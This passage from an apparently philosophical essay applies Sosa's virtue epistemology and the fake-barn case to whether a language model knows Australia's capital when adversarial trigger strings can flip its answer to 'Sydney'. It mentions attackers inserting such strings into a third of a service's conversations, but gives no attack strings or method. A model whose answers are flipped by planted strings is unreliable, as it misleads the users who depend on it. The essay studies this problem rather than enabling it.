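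But every competence needs suitable conditions. Nobody can tell a barn from a silo in complete darkness or while badly concussed. García Rodríguez says in a note that both of the visual abilities he describes assume good light and a perceiver who is psychologically and neurologically fit. A driver can recognise barns now even if he would fail when concussed. Similarly, a model can be competent to answer a plain question even if it would fail when someone added gibberish, and its correct answer to the plain question can come from that competence.

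This would be too generous if we could choose the conditions freely. For example, the condition "when no text is present that would flip the answer" would make a model competent at every question it happened to get right. We have to be able to check the conditions without knowing whether the answer is correct, as we can check that the light is good. They also have to include the ordinary variety of real questions, with their spelling mistakes, greetings and pasted documents. If a random document were enough to make a model get Australia's capital wrong, the model would lack the relevant competence in any tool where users often paste in documents, even if nobody attacked it.

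The competence also has to be for the right task. García Rodríguez argues that a talented golfer who hits a hole-in-one is lucky, because her skill is in getting the ball near the hole. A model that could reliably name some important Australian city, and happened to name the capital, would be lucky in the same way, so its answer would not be apt, with or without trigger strings.

The case is harder if attackers add trigger strings to a third of a service's conversations, because gibberish is then part of the model's usual conditions, and its competence may not cover them. But we would still say that a driver who lives where it is foggy most days can recognise a barn on a clear day. If the model is like him, it keeps its competence in the conversations that attackers leave alone, and on Sosa's view it knows the capital in those conversations.

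The fog comparison doesn't help as much if Henry lacks knowledge. In thick fog the driver sees nothing and makes no judgement, whereas the model confidently answers "Sydney". Someone who denies that Henry knows will count that answer as a nearby error, unless the trigger string works more like the geography teacher's sedative than like a façade. Which one it resembles more depends on what the string does inside the model.
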